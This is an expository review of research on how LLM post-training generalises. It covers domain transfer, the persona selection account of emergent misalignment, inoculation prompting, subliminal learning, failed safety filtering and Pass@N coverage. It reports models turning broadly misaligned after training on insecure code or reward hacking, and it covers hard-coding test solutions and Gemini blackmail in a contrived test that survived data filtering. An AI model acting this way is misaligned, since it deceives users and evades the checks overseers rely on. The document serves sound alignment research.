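The knowledge copy's average reward rose by 71% during training, so it was learning to solve its training problems, yet it did significantly worse than the starting model on the knowledge-intensive tests. Fino1-8B, a published model trained on financial problems, similarly fell from 61.1% to 28.7% on LegalBench and lost almost four points on finance itself. If training on knowledge-intensive problems doesn't help with these tests, we can't conclude much about mathematics from the failure of mathematics training to help. Law, medicine and finance may each depend on separate facts, or the training problems may have been too unlike the tests.

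Hu and colleagues explain the results by the pattern of reasoning that each domain requires. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, solve up to 100 tasks from each test, and had GPT-4o label every step of the solutions as planning, calculating, checking and so on. They then compared how often each kind of step occurred in two domains, using the Jeffreys divergence:

J(P, Q) = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) ln(pᵢ / qᵢ),

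where pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of step i in the two domains. The divergence is zero when the shares are identical. It came to 0.18 between mathematics and code, 0.29 between mathematics and the knowledge-intensive tests, and 0.69 between code and those tests.

That ordering fits the finding that mathematics helps programming. But the divergence is the same in both directions, so it can't explain why the knowledge copy improved significantly at mathematics while the mathematics copy got worse on the knowledge-intensive tests. Similarity of reasoning can therefore be only part of the explanation.

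The gap between in-domain and out-of-domain results stayed at about five points when the researchers used a different reinforcement learning algorithm and when they started from Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. But with the Llama model, mathematics training also raised out-of-domain accuracy by 1.41 points, a small but significant gain. Longer training widened the gap. After 100 steps of mathematics training, a copy of the original model had gained 1.74 points in-domain and lost 0.31 elsewhere. After 1,200 steps, it had gained 4.72 and lost 1.47.

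### Why the training method matters

Huan and colleagues came to a more favourable view of reinforcement learning after evaluating more than 20 open reasoning models. They divided their tests into mathematics, other reasoning (programming, science, planning and healthcare examinations) and tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions or answering questions in a conversation. For a group g containing |B| tests, the average relative gain is

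ΔR(g) = (1/|B|) Σ (R′ − R) / R,

where R and R′ are the scores on a test before and after training. The Transferability Index is then

TI(g) = 100 × ΔR(g) / ΔR(mathematics).

An index of 50 means that scores in the group rose, in relative terms, by half as much as scores in mathematics.

On the tasks that need little reasoning, all nine supervised models listed had a negative index, ranging from −3.1 to −166.3, while five of the six models trained by reinforcement learning had a positive one. This comparison is not quite fair, because seven of the nine supervised models started as finished assistants and all six reinforcement learning models started as base models. A base model has much more room to improve at following instructions than a finished assistant, which already does it well and can easily get worse.

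The controlled experiment removes that difference by training two copies of one model, Alibaba's base model Qwen3-14B-Base, on 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy was trained with supervised fine-tuning on solutions written by a larger model, Qwen3-32B, and the other with reinforcement learning. Average accuracy in mathematics rose from 27.7% to 49.8% with supervised fine-tuning and to 53.8% with reinforcement learning. On a programming test, the supervised copy fell from 29.7% to 21.9%, while the reinforcement learning copy rose to 40.6%. On a test of following instructions, the supervised copy fell from 69.2% to 42.3%, while the reinforcement learning copy stayed at about 70%.

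Reinforcement learning clearly did better, but the gains spread less widely than the indices suggest. For other reasoning, the index was 79.6 for reinforcement learning and 68.6 for supervised fine-tuning. Both figures depend mostly on ACPBench, a multiple-choice test of planning. The starting model scored 10.7% on it, below what guessing would normally score, and both fine-tuned copies scored above 65%, probably because they had learned to give a clear final answer. Without ACPBench, the index calculated from the published scores is about 15 for reinforcement learning and about zero for supervised fine-tuning.

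The index can also be high because a model learned very little mathematics. Huan and colleagues trained another copy on solutions that Qwen3-32B wrote without its long reasoning. Its average mathematics score rose by less than five points, to 32.3%. Its index for other reasoning was 741.5, by far the highest of the three, because the formula divided a large gain on ACPBench by a very small gain in mathematics.

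These results conflict less with those of Hu and colleagues than the conclusions suggest. On the healthcare examinations, the reinforcement learning copy improved only from 37.6% to 40.2%. Its largest gains were on tests where the base model had scored very badly. Hu's team started from a model that could already reason and answer questions, so their training had fewer faults to correct.

Supervised fine-tuning seems to do more damage because it changes more of what a model writes. Huan and colleagues gave models a request for a resignation email and counted the tokens whose rank among likely next tokens had shifted from the starting model's. They found 14 for the reinforcement learning copy and 158 for a supervised copy, including many instances of "Wait" and other words typical of working through a mathematics problem. The supervised copy brought a habit from its mathematics training to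 a task where the habit was useless. A disposition therefore spread from narrow data in an experiment where the same method made programming worse. This example is only one email, but the copies also differed across whole tests in how far their token probabilities had moved from the starting model's.

In the ICML 2026 version of their paper, Huan and colleagues attribute the better transfer to on-policy training, in which a model learns from text it has written itself. They report that this holds whether the model learns from worked examples, as in supervised training, or from rewards, as in reinforcement learning. A model's own text already fits its usual way of writing, so learning from it should change the model less.

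Total scores can hide damage to particular abilities. Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *How and Why LLMs Generalize*, a follow-up that shares an author with that paper. They separated reasoning into calculation, listing all possible cases, simulating a process, recalling facts and finding errors. Models trained by reinforcement learning kept a fairly even profile. Supervised models often became much better at one ability, usually calculation or finding errors, and fell below their starting level at others, such as simulation. Both kinds of model transferred only weakly from mathematics to tasks that need little reasoning.

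Reinforcement learning can erode general abilities too. For models that handle both images and text, *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (2026) proposes revisiting general material during training and shifting the emphasis towards whichever abilities are lagging. This preserved general abilities in models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and also improved their reasoning.

### Which domains gain from others

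Showing which subjects benefit from training on others requires more than two or three broad domains. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) used six: mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and tables. The logic problems include zebra puzzles, which give clues about several people and ask who lives where and does what. In simulation, the model predicts what a piece of code will output without running it. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 base models with 7 and 32 billion parameters separately on 3,000 problems from each domain, continuing each run until accuracy stopped rising.

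Performance in mathematics, code and science improved when the models were trained on other domains, but performance in logic, simulation and tables improved substantially only with training in those same domains. The pattern was much the same at both model sizes. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the base models' pretraining had included a lot of mathematics, code and science, so almost any reasoning training could bring out those abilities. They did not measure how often each subject appeared in the pretraining data, so this remains a hypothesis.

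Difficulty is another possible explanation. Training on other domains clearly raised scores on the easier mathematics and code tests, but raised them much less on harder ones, such as AIME 2024. The lowest starting scores hardly changed. Familiarity and difficulty are hard to separate because familiar subjects are usually easier. Either way, training on another domain seems to help most where the model is already close to succeeding.

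The difficulty of the training problems can also change how training in one domain affects another. Cheng and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on either an ordinary mix of mathematics problems or a set of mostly hard ones. The hard set raised its best accuracy on AIME 2024 from 15.8% to 21.7%, but the model scored only 73.1% on HumanEval, compared with 82.3% after the ordinary mix.

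Mathematics also appears to gain from logic puzzles more easily than puzzles gain from mathematics. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues study how skill transfers to mathematics in a 7-billion-parameter model post-trained only on puzzles. A subject that improves after such different kinds of training may depend partly on general habits, such as choosing a suitable approach. Determining whether reinforcement learning merely selects such approaches or builds new abilities requires other evidence, including Pass@N, the share of problems a model solves at least once in N attempts.

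### The objection from small scale

All of these experiments used relatively little training and open models that are small by frontier standards. The three runs by Hu's team needed only eight graphics processors. A larger model might learn more general lessons from the same problems, or transfer might appear only after much longer training.

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, tested the effect of size. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on more than 50,000 mathematics problems, repeating each configuration three times. In mathematics, the share of problems that a model failed, L, fell predictably with the amount of training data, D:

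log L = −k(N) log D + E(N), with k(N) = K / (1 + N₀/N).

Here N is the number of parameters, E(N) sets the starting level, and k(N) measures how efficiently the model learns. Efficiency rises with size but levels off towards K. With the values Tan and colleagues fitted for base models, doubling the data cuts failures by about 3% for a model with 7 billion parameters and about 9% for one with 72 billion.

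Transfer from mathematics showed no sign of growing in the same way, even in models with 72 billion parameters. Accuracy on programming and science questions stayed nearly flat at every size, although the models improved on four mathematics tests outside their training data. Training made the larger models worse at zebra puzzles, most noticeably those with 14 billion parameters. The puzzle and science tests had only 200 questions each and the programming test had 164, so they could easily miss a gain of two or three points. The puzzles also require answers in a fixed table format, and some of the decline may come from models no longer following that format.

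This answers the objection about size better than the objection about the amount of training. Hu's team found that more training widened the gap, but over only 1,200 steps on a very small model. A result from OpenAI counts against a strict version of the claim. The model that Jagadeesh and colleagues trained partly on good conduct also improved at graduate-level science and software engineering. This shows that accuracy can rise on tasks quite unlike the training data, though it doesn't test whether one skill improves another, because that part of the training rewarded conduct.

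### Broad competence from many domains

A model can become good at many subjects without much transfer between them if its developers train it on many domains, so the broad competence of frontier models does not refute the claim that skills transfer poorly. Hu and colleagues point out that existing reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 learned from mixed data, which makes it hard to tell what any one domain contributed.

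Cheng and colleagues tested mixed training by combining their six sets of 3,000 problems. The resulting model did about as well on each domain as a model trained on that domain alone, and sometimes better. This shows that the six domains hardly interfered with one another and that a single model could hold all the gains at once. It does not show that mixing is more efficient, because the combined set was six times as large.

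They then trained two models, Guru-7B and Guru-32B, on all 92,000 of their problems and compared them with open models trained from the same Qwen2.5 base models. Across 17 tests, Guru-7B averaged 43.3% and the best rival of its size 35.4%, while Guru-32B averaged 54.2% and its best rival 47.5%. The difference was largest on zebra puzzles, where Guru-7B scored 39.4% and no rival of its size scored above 1%. Specialisation still had an advantage on AIME 2024, where the larger version of Open-Reasoner-Zero, a rival trained with a focus on mathematics, scored 47.5% and Guru-32B scored 34.9%.

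Mixing domains does not always work so well. Hu and colleagues trained another copy of their small model on about 13,300 problems from each of their three domains. It gained 1.91 points in programming but lost 2.17 on the knowledge-intensive tests and 3.62 in mathematics. Measurement may account for part of the loss in mathematics, because two versions of their one-epoch mathematics run scored 87.1% and 72.6% on the same test. The mixed copy also saw only a third as many problems from each domain as the specialised copies, whereas Cheng's mixed model saw just as many.

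Cheng and colleagues compared models on 17 tests, two of which lay outside all six training domains. One tested instruction following and the other covered miscellaneous tasks. Guru-7B scored slightly below the best rival of its size on these two tests. Guru-32B matched the best rival of its size on instruction following and beat it by 5.5 points on the miscellaneous tasks. The smaller model's advantage from broad training therefore came entirely from domains covered in training, and only the larger model showed some sign of a gain beyond them.

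## Training data as evidence about who is speaking

One explanation of emergent misalignment is that training examples act as evidence about the character whose words the model is producing. Someone who slips security flaws into a beginner's code is probably not a careful, honest assistant. A model trained to produce such code therefore becomes more likely to write as a malicious character, even when it answers questions unrelated to code, such as those about marriage or money.

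### The persona selection model

The best-known version of this explanation is the persona selection model, which Marks and colleagues at Anthropic named and described in February 2026, crediting the idea to earlier writers. It holds that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that fine-tuning then gives more weight to those that would have produced the fine-tuning data. The favoured character then answers whatever the user asks, including questions that have little to do with that data.

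One can predict the effect of a training example by asking what sort of character would give that answer to that prompt. This approach also covers results that don't involve malice. In one experiment that Marks and colleagues cite, a model trained to use archaic bird names also gave the number of US states as 38, because a person who uses those names probably lives in the nineteenth century. Descriptions of a character can also serve as evidence. Another model was trained on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. It answered in German when prompted to respond as Pangolin, although its training included no demonstrations of this.

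A stricter test is whether a model takes on the character its training data suggest. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) took a model with no safety training and fine-tuned it on narrow sets of safe answers about harassment or illegal activity, written to fit different ethical outlooks. The resulting models became safer even in categories the researchers had removed from the data. They also took on the expected outlook. A model trained on consequentialist answers, which judge acts by their results, agreed significantly more with consequentialist beliefs than with beliefs based on duty. Some of that agreement may come directly from the arguments in the training answers, but those arguments less easily explain the wider gain in safety.

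The persona selection model also offers a reason why skills spread less than dispositions. Marks and colleagues compare a language model to an author, whose characters can know only what the author knows. An author who thinks that water boils at 50°C will write a physicist who thinks so too. The persona determines what the assistant tries to do, and the model's abilities limit how well it succeeds. A new persona can therefore change how the model behaves on every subject without making it better at law or algebra.

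### An example in odds

In its strictest form, the explanation treats fine-tuning as probability theory treats new evidence. Suppose the author of the training answers is either reckless or careful. Bayes' rule gives

odds after training = odds before × Π P(yᵢ | xᵢ, reckless) / P(yᵢ | xᵢ, careful),

where xᵢ is a prompt, yᵢ is its answer, and Π means that the ratios for all the examples are multiplied together.

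If the odds that an author is reckless start at 1 to 999, and ten independent examples are each twice as likely to come from a reckless author, the odds multiply by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. They become 1,024 to 999, a probability of about 51%. Ten more such examples would raise it to 99.9%. Weak evidence adds up quickly, which is why Betley's 90 facts about Hitler, each harmless on its own, could have such an effect.

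If the prompt asks for flawed code, a careful author would supply it too, so each ratio is close to one and the odds stay near 1 to 999. On this account, that is why the educational version of the insecure code did so much less harm.

If a character starts with a weight of zero, no amount of evidence can raise it, because zero multiplied by any number is still zero. Skills have the same limit. A base model has read both good and bad code and can write both, so training on good code can favour the more competent author. But once a model writes code as well as it can, it has no better author to select, and more evidence of competence makes no difference. On this account, skills can spread this way only while a model is performing below its ability.

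### Where training departs from the arithmetic

Fine-tuning does not calculate odds but adjusts the model's weights in small steps. The difference is visible even in a toy model that is just a mixture of the two authors. Let w be the weight of the reckless author and r the probability, given an example, that the reckless author wrote it. If a single adjustable number sets w through an S-shaped curve, the push on that number from each example is

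r − w.

Suppose the model gives the reckless author a weight w of 0.001, and an example is twice as likely to come from that author as from the other. The probability r that the reckless author wrote the example is then about 0.002, and the push, r − w, is about 0.001. If the two authors start with equal weight, r is two thirds and the push is one sixth, about 167 times as large. Bayes' rule would double the odds in both cases, but gradient training raises the weight of a rare author slowly at first, at a rate that also depends on the step size.

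The toy model also leaves a gap in the explanation, because Bayes' rule alters only the characters' weights, whereas gradient training can also alter the characters themselves. With r at 0.002, the careful author gets 99.8% of the credit for each piece of insecure code, so most of the training signal goes towards teaching the careful author to write it, which would be a narrow change. Marks and colleagues reply that deep learning probably favours reusing what a network already has, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones into wings and flippers. This is plausible, but it is an extra assumption that does not follow from the odds.

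The strict arithmetic also predicts a larger change than occurred. Betley's dataset contained thousands of examples, and if each one doubled the odds that the author was reckless, a few dozen would make this practically certain. Yet GPT-4o still gave ordinary answers most of the time. Defenders can point out that the examples resemble one another, so each adds much less evidence than an independent example would, and that insecure code also fits a sarcastic or incompetent author, who would answer other questions differently.

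Marks and colleagues themselves consider the strict version too strong. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user said they would ask about a harmless dice problem if a coin landed heads, or for help poisoning a city's water supply if tails. When asked to continue the user's text, the model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many variants of the test, its pretrained version usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability. If post-training had only changed which character speaks as the assistant, it should not have changed the model's prediction of a user's coin flip.

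Gradient training can evidently build some abilities that a model lacks, though with more difficulty than it selects existing ones. Marks and colleagues cite one experiment in which models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their pretraining data, and another in which small models seemed to learn to solve difficult chess puzzles from scratch.

### Changing the prompt and keeping the answers

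If the account is right, the same bad answers should have a different effect when the prompt gives an innocent reason for them. Two papers from October 2025, both called *Inoculation Prompting*, turned this idea into a training method. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues changed the training prompts to request the unwanted behaviour, for example by telling the model to hard-code solutions that pass the tests. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues added a short instruction during training and left it out during testing.

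In Tan's simplest experiment, GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned on mathematics answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught it both habits. When every training example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, often in capitals, although the fine-tuning data contained no English answers.

The same method worked against emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues used three datasets that made GPT-4.1 misaligned: insecure code, reward hacking, and unpopular tastes in art and music, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. With the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant", the models became much less misaligned in each case but still learned the narrow behaviour. The result for unpopular tastes is surprising because those answers contain nothing harmful. The researchers suggest that the model detects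 ill intent in them. Perhaps such tastes are more common among the trolls and contrarians in the pretraining data.

The meaning of the instruction matters. An instruction that described code with subtle errors prevented most of the misalignment, but a similarly worded placebo, which said only that users often ask for code, did not. In another test, the researchers first taught a small model that "Bob" speaks Spanish and "Alice" writes in capitals. "You are Bob" then worked about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish, although "You are Alice" had a weaker effect. Wichers and colleagues found that the more strongly a prompt brings out a trait before training, the better it tends to work. In terms of the odds, the more probable a prompt makes the behaviour, the closer the ratio is to one.

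Tan and colleagues give a simpler explanation that does not rely on characters. A prompt that makes the answers less surprising leaves less error for training to correct, so the model changes less. This would hold whether the trait was malice or speaking Spanish. Inoculation is therefore evidence that the effect of training depends on what the prompt leads the model to expect, but weaker evidence that the expectation is about a person.

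Riché and Warncke (2026) examined seven set-ups in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* and proposed a rival explanation. Because the instruction is present in training and absent in testing, the model may simply associate the bad behaviour with the instruction. Several results fit this view. Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculated models became misaligned when a prompt resembled the inoculation prompt, even if it had the opposite meaning. Tan's team found that the prompt "You write secure code" could bring out broad misalignment, which is hard to explain as a reasonable inference about the speaker. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented word to mark the bad behaviour, and negating the sentence that contained the word often failed to stop the misalignment.

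Good traits can become tied to the instruction in the same way. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Don't Inoculate Everything* points out that if every example of a wanted trait also carries the instruction, the data give no evidence that the trait should appear without it.

Attachment alone can't explain the placebo result, because the placebo was also present in training and absent in testing. Both processes probably contribute. How much each contributes matters in practice because Anthropic has used inoculation to train its own models. Dubiński and colleagues found less hidden misalignment, though still some, when a model trained on its own answers or on answers that included reasoning.

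Their other experiments are evidence against the assumption that one character answers every question. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which contained poison, always in fish dishes. The model gave no misaligned answers when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. They describe such models as having "conditional personas". This is consistent with the odds, because the harmless recipes are evidence against an author who is malicious about everything. When all the data are bad, an author who is malicious about everything and one who is malicious about a single subject fit equally well, so the first is favored only if it was more probable before training on those data. It probably was, since people who are malicious about only one subject must be rare in human writing.

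### Traits that pass through numbers

Cloud and colleagues found that a model's traits can pass to another model through lists of numbers that seem to reveal nothing about their author's character, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes the main experiment. A teacher model instructed to love owls wrote number sequences, and a student model trained on those sequences came to prefer owls too. The researchers had filtered out anything that referred to the trait, so the data lacked clues like the 666 in Betley's experiment with an evil model's numbers. The effect occurs mainly when teacher and student start from the same model.

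In later experiments, students acquired traits without seeing any text from which they could work out the teacher's character. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, had students write their own answers to harmless prompts, while a misaligned teacher supplied only the probabilities it would have given to the students' words. The students became misaligned, and more so than students trained on the teacher's answers. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a trait passed to the student through the scores that a judge model gave to its attempts.

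Defenders have a good reply, at least for number sequences. The odds depend on the probabilities that the student assigns, which can differ from those of a human reader. Blank and colleagues tested this by steering models with the average change that the trait instruction made to a model's activations. Steering a model towards a trait raised the probability it assigned to number sequences from a teacher with that trait, provided the teacher was a copy of the same model. The logarithm of the factor by which the probability rose is the evidence term in the odds formula. A direction from OLMo, another open model, made Qwen's numbers less probable, which helps explain why the effect rarely transfers between models.

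Of the 16 animals they tested, there were four that steering never made Qwen name as its favourite, and none of those four preferences passed to a student. This parallels the starting weight of zero. Tan and colleagues also saw early signs that inoculation blocks subliminal learning, as expected if the instruction already accounts for the peculiarities of the numbers. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes how to recover hidden traits from such data in the form of written prompts.

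This reply keeps the arithmetic but makes the explanation less appealing. The original version was appealing because anyone could see why bad code suggests a bad character. If the evidence can be a statistical quirk of one model, nobody can predict the result of training by reading the data.

The effect also depends on training details that do not appear in Bayes' rule. Blank and colleagues obtained it only with low-rank training and an optimiser that scales the step for each weight separately. With plain gradient descent, a few very large gradients overwhelmed the signal. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) states the dependence on low-rank training in its title. Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether the same is true of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which show the effect reliably, because the company does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

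Abilities can also pass between models in this way. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work in which a student model learned to predict the outputs of a small network with random weights. That ability has no connection with any character in human writing, so persona selection can't fully explain how unrelated data change a model.

### Traits that survive filtering

Developers often train new models on answers from older ones and would like to remove unwanted traits by deleting the examples that show them. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* reports that this works surprisingly badly. The researchers studied three traits of Gemini 3 Flash: distress when told repeatedly that it is wrong, disbelief that the year is 2026, and blackmail in a contrived test. They fine-tuned the pretrained version of the model on 10,000 prompts from Olmo, an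 open model. The disbelief and the blackmail appeared when the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the answers, but largely did not when other companies' models had answered the same prompts.

The researchers then looked for the examples responsible. Answers in 734 of the 10,000 examples mentioned a date. Deleting those examples had almost no effect on the disbelief, but keeping their prompts and replacing Gemini's answers with Olmo's removed it. The results were the same for blackmail, with 540 prompts that had led to role-play.

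The odds provide a possible explanation. Deleting 734 examples removes some evidence for a Gemini-like author but leaves more than 9,000 other examples. Replacing the answers adds evidence for a different author on the subject where the trait appears. Google DeepMind considers its results mild support for explanations of this kind, partly because the disbelief rose smoothly with the share of Gemini answers. It also considers them evidence against subliminal learning, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash did not start from the same weights.

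But the three traits did not vary together. The distress depended on the choice of prompts and hardly at all on which model answered them, so the student did not simply inherit one Gemini character. The experiments also don't rule out that filtering fails because the remaining examples contain milder traces of each behaviour.

### When the characters blur

The persona selection model assumes that a model still has a repertoire of distinct characters after fine-tuning. Costa and Vicente, in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that harmful training damages this repertoire. They asked four models to answer 30 questions about morality in each of 100 roles, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants. The models answered every question ten times, each time with a rating from 0 to 5.

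After training on insecure code, the models gave more extreme ratings. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 in 73% of its answers, compared with 19% before fine-tuning and 48% after training on secure code. Ratings also became less consistent when a model answered the same question repeatedly in the same role. The measure of consistency fell by 75% on average after insecure code, but also by 60% after secure code, so most of this loss comes from fine-tuning in general. When ratings varied after secure code, they usually differed by one point, while after insecure code they more often differed by two or more.

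General damage does not seem to be the cause. None of the four models became detectably less accurate on a knowledge test, and GPT-4o made no mistakes in 300 simple look-up tasks with the same answer format. The answers did not look like a villain's either. When Costa and Vicente told the original models to play toxic characters, the ratings for care and fairness dropped, but those ratings stayed high for models trained on insecure code and given no role.

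Costa and Vicente accept that a model can both shift towards a darker character and lose some of its ability to keep characters distinct. Their evidence for the loss is mixed. The average ratings for different roles moved further apart, by 70% across the four models, whereas one would expect them to move closer together if the roles were merging. They attribute the increase to the extreme answers. In the final layers of one model, the differences between roles were concentrated in fewer directions after training on insecure code than before fine-tuning or after training on secure code, but they trained that model only once on each dataset.

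Defenders of the persona selection model could also treat the blurring as poor acting. Marks and colleagues explain other strange behaviour, such as a model contradicting itself over whether 3 + 5 is 8, as a failed attempt to portray a character with inconsistent traits. But then a coherent villain would count as successful selection and an incoherent one as selection badly carried out. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that the persona selection model does not predict how coherent the new character will be. Costa and Vicente suggest an experiment that could separate the two ideas by fine-tuning a model on harmful data while also training it to keep its original answers in each role. If it still became broadly misaligned with its other characters intact, the misalignment would not depend on the collapse.

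## What reinforcement learning changes in a model's reasoning

If the persona selection model is right, emergent misalignment results largely from selecting what the model had already learned. Training in mathematics might work the same way. A base model might solve a hard problem in one attempt out of fifty, and reinforcement learning might only make successful attempts more common. In that case, the difference between selection and acquisition could not explain why dispositions spread more widely than skills.

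### Pass@N and the coverage dispute

Accuracy on a single attempt can't distinguish selection from acquisition, because it rises in both cases. Researchers therefore use Pass@N, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in N attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If a model solves a problem in 0.1% of its attempts, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds rises from 0.1% with one attempt to 64% with 1,024. Pass@N at large N, often called coverage, therefore counts abilities that the model uses very rarely.

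Training can raise Pass@1 while lowering coverage. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 10% of its attempts, and training raises one rate to 60% and lowers the other to zero. Pass@1 rises from 10% to 30%, but Pass@1024 falls from almost 100% to 50%.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. Models trained by reinforcement learning did better on a single attempt, but their base models solved more problems when allowed tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about nine percentage points when each had 128 attempts per problem. In another experiment, the success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% for a single attempt, while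 the share solved within 256 attempts kept falling. Yue and colleagues conclude that this training makes a model find solutions more reliably but does not add new ones.

A model with hundreds of attempts will sometimes reach the right number through bad reasoning, so the researchers read the solutions to the hardest problems that each model had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The results were similar in programming, where lucky guesses are unlikely because a program has to pass every test. The evidence that the base model could have written the trained model's solutions is weaker. The base model assigned those solutions a high probability, but the researchers checked this on only two problems.

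Distillation, which is supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions, had a different effect. A distilled model with 7 billion parameters stayed well ahead of its base model no matter how many attempts each had. Unlike reinforcement learning, distillation trains a model on another model's solutions, which are an obvious source of new abilities.

*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) came to the opposite conclusion about reinforcement learning, reporting that coverage grew with prolonged training. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reported that the gains were largest on tasks where the base model's coverage was low. Yue's team had left open whether much more training would change their result.

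In October 2026, Cheng, Huang and colleagues showed that a single training run can raise coverage on some tests and lower it on others. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 48,000 mathematics problems and sampled 1,024 responses to every problem in six tests. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Test | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@1024 before | Pass@1024 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
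| MATH500 (mathematics) | 73.0 | 87.1 | 97.8 | 96.6 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 15.7 | 33.5 | 90.0 | 83.3 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 12.0 | 24.0 | 76.7 | 83.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 36.7 | 46.0 | 100.0 | 97.5 |
| CodeContests (programming) | 19.7 | 25.8 | 63.1 | 63.7 |
| BoxNet (planning) | 3.8 | 9.9 | 34.0 | 51.0 |

Several of the changes in coverage mean little. The fall on AIME 2024 comes from two of its 30 problems. The base model had solved one of them three times in 1,024 attempts and the other once. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. GPQA is multiple choice, so repeated random guessing would reach almost 100% coverage.

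The BoxNet result is more convincing because the task, planning how to move coloured boxes to their targets, is hard to do by luck. The rise from 34% to 51% also fits Liu's observation, because the base model rarely succeeded. After training on the same mathematics problems, Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT increased its BoxNet coverage from 16% to 30%, even though its Pass@1 fell from 9.1% to 7.3%. On one problem, it produced no correct plans in 1,024 attempts before training and 749 afterwards.

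### Fewer strategies, and some unfamiliar ones

Higher coverage could come from new strategies or from more frequent use of rare ones. To distinguish the two, Cheng, Huang and colleagues compared 16 responses from the base model with 16 from the mathematics-trained model on each of 240 questions. Another language model described the main strategy in each response, then grouped the descriptions without knowing which model had written the responses. Responses that differed only in notation or in calculation errors counted as using the same strategy.

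The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. One programming question asks for the smallest difference between two numbers that are at least a given distance apart in a list. In 16 responses, the base model used binary search (repeatedly halving a sorted list) eight times, compared pairs one by one six times, and used another method twice. The trained model used binary search in all 16 of its responses.

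In 487 of its 3,840 responses (12.7%), the trained model used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 responses to the same question. On another programming question, for example, the base model always compared positions directly, while the trained model used binary search in 11 of 16 responses. But the base model had used binary search on the question about differences, so the trained model was probably applying an existing method to a different question.

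Sixteen responses are also too few to establish that a strategy is new. A strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in any of them. A second batch of base-model responses would therefore also contain some strategies missing from the first, so the 12.7% figure doesn't measure how many strategies are new.

### A model of strategy and execution

Cheng, Huang and colleagues built a mathematical model to find out how much a change in strategy preferences could explain by itself. It divides a response to problem x into choosing a strategy z, with probability π(z | x), and executing it, which succeeds with probability R(x, z). The total chance of success is

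P(success | x) = Σ π(z | x) · R(x, z),

where the sum covers the valid strategies, meaning those that can solve the problem. Training can raise this total by improving either the choice or the execution.

On the training problems, the rewards make valid strategies more probable and invalid ones less so. The model includes a penalty for moving away from the starting probabilities. When that penalty is very small, training removes the invalid strategies almost completely and leaves the valid ones in their original proportions to one another.

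These changes carry over to a new problem x′ to the extent that it resembles the training problems. The model represents each problem by a list of features, and a number cᵢ measures the overlap between x′ and training problem xᵢ. The new strategy probabilities are

π_after(z | x′) ∝ π_before(z | x′) × Π [π_after(z | xᵢ) / π_before(z | xᵢ)]^cᵢ,

where ∝ means that the results still have to be scaled to add up to one. If training doubles a strategy's probability on a single problem and the overlap is 0.5, the strategy's weight on the new problem grows by a factor of √2, or about 1.4. As with the odds for characters, a strategy that starts at zero stays there.

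As training continues, the strategies with the most total support from the training problems displace all the others. If S is the set of strategies that remain, each of them ends with probability

π_after(z | x′) = π_before(z | x′) / π_before(S | x′).

Suppose a base model tries strategies A, B and C on a new problem with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and training favours A and B so that C's probability falls to zero. Dividing the other two by their combined probability of 0.8 gives 0.625 for A and 0.375 for B. Assume a valid strategy always succeeds. If only B works on this problem, the success rate rises from 0.30 to 0.375, although the model has not become any better at carrying out B. If only C works, the success rate falls from 0.20 to zero. The base model would have a 97% chance of trying C at least once in 16 attempts, but the trained model would never try it.

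The same arithmetic can increase coverage. Suppose the only valid strategy starts with a probability of 0.0005 and is one of several strategies favoured by training, which start with a combined probability of 0.01. Training raises the valid strategy's probability to 0.05. Pass@1024 on this problem then rises from about 40% to almost 100%. This would look like a new ability to anyone who had sampled the base model a thousand times without success.

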